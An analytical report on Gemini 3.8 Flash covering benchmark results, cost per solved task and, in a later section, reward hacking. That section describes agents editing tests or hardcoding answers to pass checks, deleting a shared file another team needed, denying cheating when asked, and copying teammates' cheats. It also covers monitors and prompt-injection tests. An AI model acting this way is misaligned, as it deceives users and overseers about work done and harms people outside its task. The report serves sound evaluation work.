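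There is weaker evidence that scores on DeepSWE have hit a ceiling. Stanford's database lists the test as not saturated, and the best score had risen to 79% by October. Some of the remaining tasks may be unfair, but Opus 5 had room to score higher than it did.

Other models also fell this far. Terra dropped from 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 23.6% on version 4.0, and Sonnet 5 dropped from 80.4% to 12.4%. On DeepSWE, Terra was only about four points behind Opus 5. An explanation specific to Google's training would not account for Terra's results.

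### Leaked answers and training for the test

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the answers. This has happened with older coding tests. In February, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, saying it was "increasingly contaminated", and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead (OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)).

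Leaked answers probably don't explain the DeepSWE result. Datacurve kept its solutions out of the public projects and released the test only in May, two months after the latest knowledge cutoff that Google DeepMind gives for the model. Google could have used later material in post-training, but nobody has reported finding DeepSWE answers in that material. Terminal-Bench is at greater risk of leaks because its makers publish the tasks. They include marker text so that AI companies can filter the tasks out of training data, but this works only if the companies do so.

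A company can use reinforcement learning to train a model for a test without leaked answers. It needs only the tasks and a program that scores the attempts, and a public test can supply both. CodeSOTA's *DeepSWE* recommends the test for this purpose, noting that "training on it can still move yours". A model trained on the test's 113 tasks could learn the quirks of the projects and checks, and its score would then exaggerate how well it handles other code.

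There is no evidence that Google trained on DeepSWE itself. The most suspicious pattern is that from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the DeepSWE score doubled, while the score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests similar work, rose by only 6.5 points. But the rivals in Google's July table also scored between 62% and 65% on SWE-Bench Pro, so that test may have a ceiling.

Gemini's gains extend beyond DeepSWE. On FrontierCode 1.1, which tests whether code is good enough for real products, Google DeepMind reports a rise from 34.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 43.6% for 3.7 Flash. Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores also improved from 3.7 to 3.8 Flash. These scores would probably have barely moved if Google had only trained its models to pass DeepSWE.

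A milder form of training for the test is much more likely. Google may have written or bought thousands of tasks that resemble DeepSWE's, with a short request, an existing codebase and automatic checks. This is legitimate, because customers want agents that can do such work, but it would make Gemini better at these tasks than at less familiar ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-sized model, by 11.5 points on DeepSWE but scored about a point lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which supports this explanation.

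Google could also have selected for a high DeepSWE score without training on the test. If its teams compared many candidate models and released the one that scored best, they would have selected partly for luck and partly for strengths that this test happens to reward. Google has not said which tests its automatic improvement loops used.

### Differences in harness and type of work

The harness could have affected the gap in either direction. On DeepSWE, Opus 5 worked in mini-SWE-agent rather than Anthropic's Claude Code. In Terminal-Bench's own results for version 3.0, the Claude models used Claude Code. If Google's figure for Opus 5 on version 4.0 also comes from a Claude Code run, Opus 5 had a familiar harness on Terminal-Bench, where it won easily, and an unfamiliar one on DeepSWE, where it only drew level.

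Technical limits can also lower a score. Terminal-Bench reports that Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of output tokens on version 4.0, and that a larger limit, which the makers did not enable, might have helped. The outside runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1 differed from Google's figures by six to nine points, and Anthropic's DeepSWE result differed by about five. Differences of that size could hide a modest lead for Opus 5 on the older tests, but they are too small to explain most of a 33-point gap unless harnesses matter much more on long tasks.

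The type of work probably explains more of the difference. A DeepSWE task gives the agent an existing codebase and asks for a change, while Terminal-Bench 4.0 covers different fields and its tasks can take hours. In a longer task, an early mistake has more time to spoil the result, and practice at repairing web software helps little with designing a chip. Opus 5's large leads in professional work and in operating a computer fit this explanation, because those tests also require many different skills. DeepSWE is the more relevant test for a programmer with a well-defined change to make, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did as well as Opus 5 on it, but Opus 5 was clearly better on long or unfamiliar jobs.

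## What does a finished coding task cost?

Shao reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cost an average of $2.36 a task on DeepSWE v1.1 and Opus 5 cost $11.84, though the two passed about equally often. Gemini's price per token was almost seven times lower, but it used more tokens, so it was only about five times cheaper per task. That advantage will shrink in January 2027, when Google plans to double its prices.

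### Prices per token

AI companies quote prices per million tokens and charge more for output than for input. Google bills reasoning tokens as output, so customers pay for reasoning they may never read. Much of an agent's input is text the model already processed at an earlier step. The company can cache the results and charge less when the same text appears again.

| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
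|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |

Thurrott's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* gives the input and output prices for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the newer model's cache reads at $0.20, 60% less than for Opus 5, which implies that the older model's cost $0.50.

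Google introduced the discount with Gemini 3.7 Flash in August. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* reported that the new price was half Gemini 3.6 Flash's initial price. Customers whose work can wait get another 50% off through Google's batch service, while priority service costs 80% more.

### How extra steps raise the bill

The cost of a coding task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token. The number of steps matters especially, because at each step the model rereads the record of the run so far.

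Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds another 2,000 to the record, half of them written by the model. At the introductory prices, ignoring the small charge for storing the cache, a run would cost:

| | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 40,000 tokens, $0.030 | 80,000 tokens, $0.060 |
| Cached input | 380,000 tokens, $0.029 | 1,560,000 tokens, $0.117 |
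| Output | 20,000 tokens, $0.075 | 40,000 tokens, $0.150 |
| Total | $0.134 | $0.327 |

Twice as many steps cost almost two and a half times as much, because the amount of cached input roughly quadruples.

A task can therefore cost more even after a price cut. The day before Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cache reads by 75%, leaving its ordinary prices unchanged. Anthropic expected this to make typical work about 25% cheaper. But *Gemini 3.8 Flash上线* (字母AI, 2026) reports that the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests rose from $3.14 with Fable 5 to $3.76 with Fable 5.1, because the new model used more tokens.

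Token prices can exaggerate the difference in cost between two models. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that customers should compare costs per task, and gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos. Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus at the time, but it could solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which made up for much of the difference.

### Measured costs

Epoch AI records the average cost, output and number of steps for each model's DeepSWE runs. The costs per task, $2.36 for Gemini and $11.84 for Opus 5, are averages over all scored attempts, including failures. All three Opus 5 prices in the table above are 6.7 times Gemini's, but Opus 5's cost per task was only 5.0 times as high. At equal prices, Gemini's runs would therefore have cost about a third more than Opus 5's.

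Both models ran at their highest effort level. A customer could spend less on Opus 5 by lowering the setting, though it would probably solve fewer tasks.

Gemini 3.8 Flash also costs more to use than Gemini 3.7 Flash. An Intelligence Index task costs $0.58 at high effort, up from $0.40. Artificial Analysis attributes the increase to more turns and a 30% rise in output, to an average of 48,000 tokens.

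The extra turns seem to have mattered more. At $3.75 per million, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 48,000 output tokens cost $0.18, compared with about $0.14 for Gemini 3.7 Flash's roughly 37,000. The difference explains only $0.04 of the $0.18 increase in cost per task. Most of the rest must come from input tokens, which grow quickly as a run gets longer. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over very different tests.

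Index tasks are much cheaper than DeepSWE tasks partly because many of them involve no programming. The Artificial Analysis index combines nine tests. These include two coding tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SciCode, but also exam questions that a model can answer without a long run. The $0.58 figure is therefore more useful for comparing the two Flash models than for estimating what a programmer will pay.

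The discount also hid an earlier increase in the cost per task. In August, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash cost 30% less per task than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which implies about $0.57 for 3.6 Flash. But the comparison used the new half-price offer for 3.7 Flash and apparently the full price for 3.6 Flash. At full price, 3.7 Flash would have cost $0.80, 40% more than 3.6 Flash, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost $1.16, about twice as much as 3.6 Flash.

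For small jobs, Gemini 3.8 Flash's extra work may not be worth paying for. JetBrains, which makes the coding agent Junie, suggests Gemini 3.7 Flash for minor fixes in its announcement *Get Gemini 3.8 Flash for Junie, Now With 75% Off*. JetBrains calls the older model cheaper per token, but Google charges the same for both. Any saving comes from using fewer tokens, and Junie's temporary discount on 3.8 Flash could cancel it out.

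### Speed and time per task

Gemini 3.8 Flash writes about 305 tokens a second at high effort, according to 李 in *才三周Flash就换代！谷歌上新两款Gemini 3.8*, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Opus 5. Gemini would have to write almost six times as many tokens as Opus 5 to spend as long writing. The DeepSWE bills suggest the difference in token use was much smaller, so Gemini probably finished sooner, unless running the projects' tests took up most of the time.

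Those speeds come from the services that Google and Anthropic sell to developers. Nobody has published speeds for Jetski, where Google's engineers compared Gemini with Opus.

The extra tokens made Gemini 3.8 Flash slower than its predecessor. In September, Artificial Analysis reported an average of 2.5 minutes per index task, up from 2.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In August, it had reported 1.7 minutes for 3.7 Flash, so the increase is 14% or 47%, depending on which figure is used. A change in the speed of Google's service between the two measurements could explain the discrepancy.

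A model with a higher output speed also doesn't always finish first. Fable 5.1 at medium effort took 2.1 minutes on average, faster than Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. At low effort, Gemini took 0.8 minutes but scored seven points lower on the index.

### Cost per solved task

An attempt that fails still costs money. Tenten recommends dividing the total spending by the number of tasks that pass the customer's checks. With an average cost *c* per attempt and a pass rate *p*, the cost of a solved task is *c*/*p*. For DeepSWE, that gives:

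| | Cost per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $2.36 | 73.7% | About $3.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11.84 | 74.0% | $16.00 |

Gemini is still five times cheaper per finished task because the two pass rates are almost equal. This supports Google's statement in its launch post that the model does such work "at a fraction of the cost".

### Adding the cost of human review

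DeepSWE's checks run automatically, but at work a person often has to read the code and decide whether to accept it. A failed attempt then wastes that person's time as well as the tokens. If each review costs *R* and the agent tries again until it succeeds, the average number of attempts is 1/*p*, and the average cost of a solved task is:

(*c* + *R*) / *p*

On tasks like DeepSWE's, the cost of review doesn't change which model is cheaper. Both models need about 1.35 attempts per solved task, so Opus 5 costs about $13 more no matter what the reviewer is paid.

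The result can change on harder work, where the pass rates differ. The next table is only an illustration, because it combines pass rates from Terminal-Bench 4.0 (19.1% for Gemini and 51.8% for Opus 5) with costs per attempt from a different test, DeepSWE. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so a model that has just failed is no more likely to fail the next time.

| Review cost per attempt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, per solved task | Claude Opus 5, per solved task |
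|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12 | $23 |
| About $3.20 | $29 | $29 |
| $10 | $65 | $42 |
| $50 | $274 | $119 |

Opus 5 becomes cheaper once a review costs more than about $3.20. That covers just over three minutes of work by an engineer who costs $60 an hour. Few people could properly check a difficult change to a large codebase in that time.

The true threshold is probably higher. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks can take hours, so both models would probably cost more per attempt than they do on DeepSWE. If both cost ten times as much, the threshold would rise tenfold to about $32, or half an hour of the engineer's time.

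Assuming that attempts are independent probably favours Gemini, because a model may never solve some tasks however often it tries. Gemini fails more of the tasks, so retrying with it is more likely to waste money.

Cheap attempts are most useful when a computer can check them. A customer could buy five Gemini attempts on DeepSWE for the price of one from Opus 5. If each Gemini attempt had an independent 19.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the five passed would be 65% (1 − 0.809⁵), compared with 51.8% for a single Opus 5 attempt. But somebody has to write reliable checks first, and paying a person to read all five attempts instead could easily cost more than the cheaper model saved.

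### Prices from January 2027

Google will double the input, cache and output prices, so an identical run will cost twice as much. If the DeepSWE figure reflects the introductory price, as its date suggests, the average attempt will cost $4.72 and a solved task about $6.40, still well below Opus 5's $16.00.

Gemini would lose its cost advantage on the harder tasks in the illustration. Even if reviews were free, a solved task would cost about $25 with Gemini and $23 with Opus 5.

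Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, is also cheaper. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for it, and estimates that typical work costs 40% less than with Opus 5. If that saving held on DeepSWE and Opus 5.5 passed at least as often, a solved task would cost at most $9.60, or 1.5 times the cost with Gemini at full price. The gap could be smaller on long runs, because Gemini's cached input will cost $0.15 per million tokens in January, close to Opus 5.5's $0.20.

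OpenAI already had a model closer to Gemini 3.8 Flash on cost. In September, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $0.53 a task. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the same score at medium effort for $0.41 a task, which would be $0.82 at full price.

Customers will have less reason to stay with Gemini 3.8 Flash in January, when it will cost the same as Gemini 4 Hydrogen, one of Google's newer models. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Hydrogen at $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output.

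### Why Google wants a cheap coding model

Developers' use of Google's models grew faster than the company could add computing power. It rose from 10 billion to more than 16 billion tokens a minute in one quarter, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), and later reached about 22 billion a minute, or roughly 950 trillion a month. More than 9 million developers were building with the models each month, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

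A Flash model that matches Opus 5 on ordinary coding changes lets Google compete for that work with fewer chips than a Pro model would need. While chips are scarce, this makes the model worth more to Google than its low price suggests.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's longer runs offset part of this saving. If developers used 3.8 Flash instead of 3.7 for the same tasks, Google would have to generate about 30% more output and process more input. Keeping 3.7 Flash available therefore helps Google as well as customers who want to save money.

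Google is offering the model at half price even though it cannot meet demand. It may have accepted lower revenue per token to win over programmers already used to Claude Code or Codex, especially while it had no new Pro model to offer them. Google does not publish what the model costs to run, so it is unclear whether the introductory price is profitable.

More customers would not automatically give Google the training data that Pichai said it lacked. According to its price list, Google uses content from the free tier to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. Under those terms, Google cannot train its next model on the code of an online shop that pays for Gemini, though the shop can still complain about a bad fix.

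## How often does Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat on its tasks?

Gemini 3.8 Flash is cheap per solved task only if it really solved the tasks whose checks it passed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 62.8% of runs in a December 2026 test by the security company Gray Swan, the highest rate among 20 models. Opus 5, a leading rival when Gemini 3.8 Flash came out, cheated in 14.1% of runs.

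### How an agent cheats on a coding task

In the online shop with the delivery bug, one test places a €50 order and fails because the shop still charges for delivery. A developer asks an agent to make the tests pass. The agent should correct the pricing rule, but it could instead change the test's expected delivery charge from zero to the current charge. Every test would then pass and the agent would report success, but customers with €50 orders would still pay for delivery.

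This is reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems that make it easy, and describes two typical methods. One is to edit the test files. The other is hardcoding, which means writing a program that returns the right answers only for the test's own cases. In the shop, the agent might make delivery free only for the made-up customer in the test. Hardcoding is harder to notice because the test file stays the same.

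Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, because the program that scores its attempts usually checks only the result. If one attempt fixes the code and another rewrites the test, and the scoring program misses the cheat, training makes both more likely. Very hard tasks with weak checks are especially likely to teach cheating, because when the model can pass only by cheating, training reinforces the cheat alone, and more strongly.

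NIST, the US government's standards agency, writes that this is why developers must design training tasks carefully. For example, they can restore the original test files before scoring, but that doesn't prevent hardcoding.

Cheating may also lead to other misbehaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of a TechCrunch article, describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

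### Gray Swan's test

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December, is a public record of how AI models do on 17 safety tests. The company keeps the test tasks private so that they stay out of training data. According to Faisal, the reward hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

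Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes altering tests, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers' tools keep files for reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

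| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Most of these models are newer than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra makes Google look further behind than it was in September. Opus 5 is a fairer comparison, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about four and a half times as often as Opus 5 did. Google's later Gemini 4 models cheated much less often, in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs.

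With only 25 scenarios, the 95% margin of error would be about ±19 points if Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in others. Even the bottom of that range, about 44%, is far above the scores of Opus 5 and the Gemini 4 models. The difference between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 is small enough to be due to chance.

Faisal does not explain how Gray Swan decided which runs involved cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. It plants known loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Mistakes in judging could have changed Gray Swan's figures, but they would have to affect Gemini much more than Opus 5 to explain a gap of almost 49 points.

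Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which could give it a reason to please some of them. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* reports that Google itself cited Gray Swan's measurements in September to support a claim about the model's security.

TechCrunch asked Google for comment on the results, but InternetUA's translation includes no reply. The tracker's latest list of changes, dated 2 December, mentions updated charts and a credit to Meta on the reward hacking test, but no corrected scores.

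Google has not explained why the model cheats so often. Heavy reinforcement learning on coding tasks could be a cause, but Google's rivals use the method too, and their models cheated much less. The quality of the checks used in training may matter more than the amount of training. The model's persistence may also contribute. Google says 3.8 Flash "works harder", and an agent that keeps going after its honest attempts have failed has more chances to find a shortcut.

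### Cheating in ordinary use

A test of cheating needs tasks that offer a useful shortcut, and many real jobs don't, so 62.8% is not the share of a customer's jobs on which Gemini will cheat. This is true even though the French headline *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* says that the model cheats in "everyday tasks" and Gray Swan also calls the tasks ordinary.

If one job in 20 offered such a shortcut, and each model took it as often as in Gray Swan's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 31 of every 1,000 jobs and Opus 5 on about 7. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and the real one will depend on a company's code and how well the company has written its checks.

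Rates also vary a lot between tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and none cheated more than 13.9% of the time. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Sol's 12.6% cannot be compared directly with Gemini's 62.8% because the tasks and the definition of cheating were different.

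User complaints don't help much in estimating how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. These reports show that the problem exists outside laboratories, but nobody has verified them, and the collection leaves out jobs that went well.

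### Possible effects on the launch scores

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked every run for cheating. When the models weren't warned against cheating, they passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so more than a third of their passes involved cheating.

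There is no evidence that cheating raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's launch scores, but Gray Swan's test was not designed to check whether it did. On DeepSWE, the model cannot look up answers online because it has no internet access, and grading in a clean environment should stop many attempts to tamper with the checks.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 may be easier to cheat on. The Terminal-Bench team's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that agents on version 2.0 cheated most often by finding solutions on the internet. An AI judge now checks every passing run submitted to that version's leaderboard, and runs that cheated get a score of zero. Google seems to have run version 2.1 itself, so its score may not have had the same review. Gemini scored low on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so any cheating there did not raise its score much.

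### Google's own safety results

Google published several safety results with the model, but its model card includes no measure of cheating:

| Measure | What it tests | Result for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Whether replies break Google's content rules | Close to Gemini 3.7 Flash, but 5.4 points worse across several languages |
| Prompt injection | Whether the model obeys hostile instructions hidden in material it reads | Attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time |
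| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack | Unlikely to reach any of Google's thresholds |
| Reward hacking | Whether the model takes a forbidden shortcut on a harmless task | Not in the model card |

Google DeepMind calls the decline across languages slight. Its staff reviewed the flagged replies and found that most were false alarms or not egregious. The English text score improved by 0.4 points. The model refused slightly more harmless requests than its predecessor.

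Google DeepMind partly inferred its result on dangerous capabilities from its assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached none of the thresholds. It concluded that Gemini 3.8 Flash was similar enough to be unlikely to reach them either.

Google called the improvement in resisting prompt injection a "significant leap", and the later Gemini 4 models did even better in December. InternetUA reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon had the best results in Gray Swan's tracker, at 2.3% and 2.5%. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded against the worst model, from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time.

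A model can do well on all of these measures and still cheat. The developer with the delivery bug asks for nothing harmful, no attacker has hidden instructions in the code, and rewriting a test takes no dangerous skill. The agent causes the problem itself, so content filters and defences against attackers have nothing to detect.

### Letting the model work unsupervised

A company that lets Gemini 3.8 Flash work unsupervised cannot treat a passing test as proof that the job is done. This weakens one of the model's main attractions, the ability to buy several cheap attempts and keep one that passes.

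Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 20% of attempts and cheats to pass the checks in another 5%. If a company retries until an attempt passes, one in five accepted changes will be a cheat (5 of 25). On an easier task, with 75% honest passes and the same 5% of cheats, the share is about one in 16. More retries do not reduce either share, because cheats pass the checks too.

The company can make cheating harder by keeping the tests where the agent cannot edit them and running some that the agent never sees. It can also limit the agent's permissions so that the agent cannot, for example, clear a shared cache by deleting files that other teams need. NIST recommends closing loopholes and setting clear rules in the instructions, but adds that no single fix suits every case.

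Clear rules help. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some instructions than without them. Some of the cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, so a ban on one shortcut may lead an agent to look for another.

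A second AI model can review the work for cheating. Gabor and colleagues found that an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and that hidden tests added little. Long runs are harder to review. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test in which models search an agent's records for the exact commands it used to cheat. The records contain 264 commands on average, and typically only one is a cheat. The best model, Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms.

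Asking the agent whether it cheated is even less reliable. Axios reports that models in AISI's tests often did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards.

When a company runs several agents together, they can also copy each other's cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems. So if one agent rewrites the delivery test, the company should reject that attempt and remove it from the record the other agents can see.

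For important work, a person still needs to read the changes, starting with any edits to the tests. That takes time, so a company may find it cheaper to use a model that cheats less. In Gray Swan's test, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated less than a third as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from January it will cost the same per token.

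## Where does Google stand in AI coding in December 2026?

Google released four larger or newer models in the 11 weeks after Gemini 3.8 Flash, all under the name Gemini 4. The latest, Gemini 4 Neon, scored about the same as Anthropic's best models on one outside index of coding agents, at roughly half the cost per task. Other outside tests still put Google behind. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models in this period:

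| Date in 2026 | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 2 September | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| By 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected partners (public from 13 October) |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected partners (public from 10 November) |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
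| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

### Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Google's launch material compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a day, neither was its maker's best coding model.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 3 September, gives scores on the company's Coding Agent Index, which combines several coding tests. The new leader, Fable 5.1, scored 70 in Claude Code, only about three points more than Opus 5, the model Google had used for comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 67 in Codex, about the same as Opus 5 and two points more than Sol.

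GPT-6 Astra improved more on efficiency. It used a third as many tokens as Sol and a fifth as many as Opus 5. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, but a coding task cost about the same with either model.

Epoch AI also found Anthropic ahead in coding. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 scored 167 on Epoch's index of software engineering tests and GPT-6 Astra scored 164. Astra led on Epoch's overall index because it was stronger in mathematics.

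On 4 September, two days after Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI companies on its overall Intelligence Index. Anthropic and OpenAI led, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI.

### The change of index

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 on the Intelligence Index when it came out, and so did Gemini 4 Carbon eight weeks later. The two scores are on different scales because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between, so the match doesn't mean that Google made no progress.

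| Model | 2–3 September | 30 September | 27–29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | About 41 | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not yet released | 53 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not yet released | Not yet released | 59 |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon scored 53, 12 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which puts 3.8 Flash at 41. Argon was nine points behind Carbon on the October scale. Carbon was therefore much stronger than 3.8 Flash, but the two gaps shouldn't be added because they come from different scales.

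Subtracting a fixed number from an old score does not give the new one, because the models' scores changed by different amounts. Between early and late September, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about 18 points and GPT-6 Astra lost 8. In October, Astra gained 4 points and Argon lost 3, which left the two models 7 points apart after being level in September.

The choice of tests explains these differences. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis removed a science exam that had become too easy and added two tests of office work, one of which has projects that would take people weeks. GPT-6 Astra and Sol had been level the day before, but this first change put Astra four points ahead.

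By late October, the index also included Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1% at launch. The version of the index used at its launch included Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which the model scored 89.4%. A change like that would lower 3.8 Flash's index score far more than the score of a model that does well on both benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis (2026) made the largest change on 27 October, when it revised its index. Coding now counts for 25% of the index, with 15 percentage points from FrontierCode 2.0, a new private test, and 10 from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, to prevent AI companies from training on them.

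The new tests also take more work, which raised the cost of an index task with GPT-6 Astra from $3.26 in late September to $6.24 in late October. The $0.58 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September therefore cannot be compared with later figures for Gemini 4. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which keeps one continuous scale, for comparisons over time.

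### Gemini 4 Argon

Argon was Google's first model above the Flash line in more than seven months. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google first gave it to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Google opened it to paying subscribers two weeks later.

Actu Alt Plus' *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026), an analysis by a French news site, goes through the results that Google published for the public release. Argon came first on 14 of 19 tests, but on only two of the four coding tests:

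| Coding test in Google's October table | Gemini 4 Argon | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Vibe Code Bench | 91.9% | 90.3% |
| FrontierSWE | 55.0% | 65.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.4% | 66.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Argon won narrowly on the tests where scores were already high and lost by about ten points on the longer, harder ones. Its lead on DeepSWE is small enough that it could be due to chance. Opus 5.5 averaged 73.3% over the four tests, GPT-6 Astra 71.9% and Argon 70.6%.

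Argon was still a large improvement on Gemini 3.8 Flash. It scored only four points higher on DeepSWE, but its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score was three times as high. In Google's own tables, Google's gap to Anthropic's current Opus model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 shrank from 33 points in September to 9 in October, even though Anthropic had replaced Opus 5 with a better model.

Argon came closer to Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in outside tests than in Google's own table. Artificial Analysis measured Argon at 57% and Opus 5.5 at 60%. Almost all of the difference between the two gaps comes from Opus 5.5's score, which was nearly seven points higher in Google's table. Google may have copied a result that Anthropic obtained in its own harness. Artificial Analysis also measured Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64%, so Anthropic's mid-sized model beat Google's new flagship too.

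### Argon on FrontierCode 2.0

Argon did much worse on a coding test that Google had not included in its table. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes FrontierCode, in which an agent has to change real open-source software well enough for the project's maintainers to accept the change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version on 27 October and gives scores on both:

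| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |

On the older version, Argon was seven points behind Opus 5.5. On the new one, it was 19 points behind.

More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. The model solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check. The requests also leave out more detail. Cognition's criteria include whether an agent told about a bug in one place also finds it in a related place, such as the basket page in the delivery-bug example.

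Terminal-Bench 4.0, by contrast, tends to spell out what the agent must produce. Cognition quotes one task that lists the required functions, the features to leave out and the speed the program must reach. An agent that meets detailed specifications well can still be poor at working out what a colleague meant. Google's strike team had been working on this weakness since April, and the result suggests the team still had work to do.

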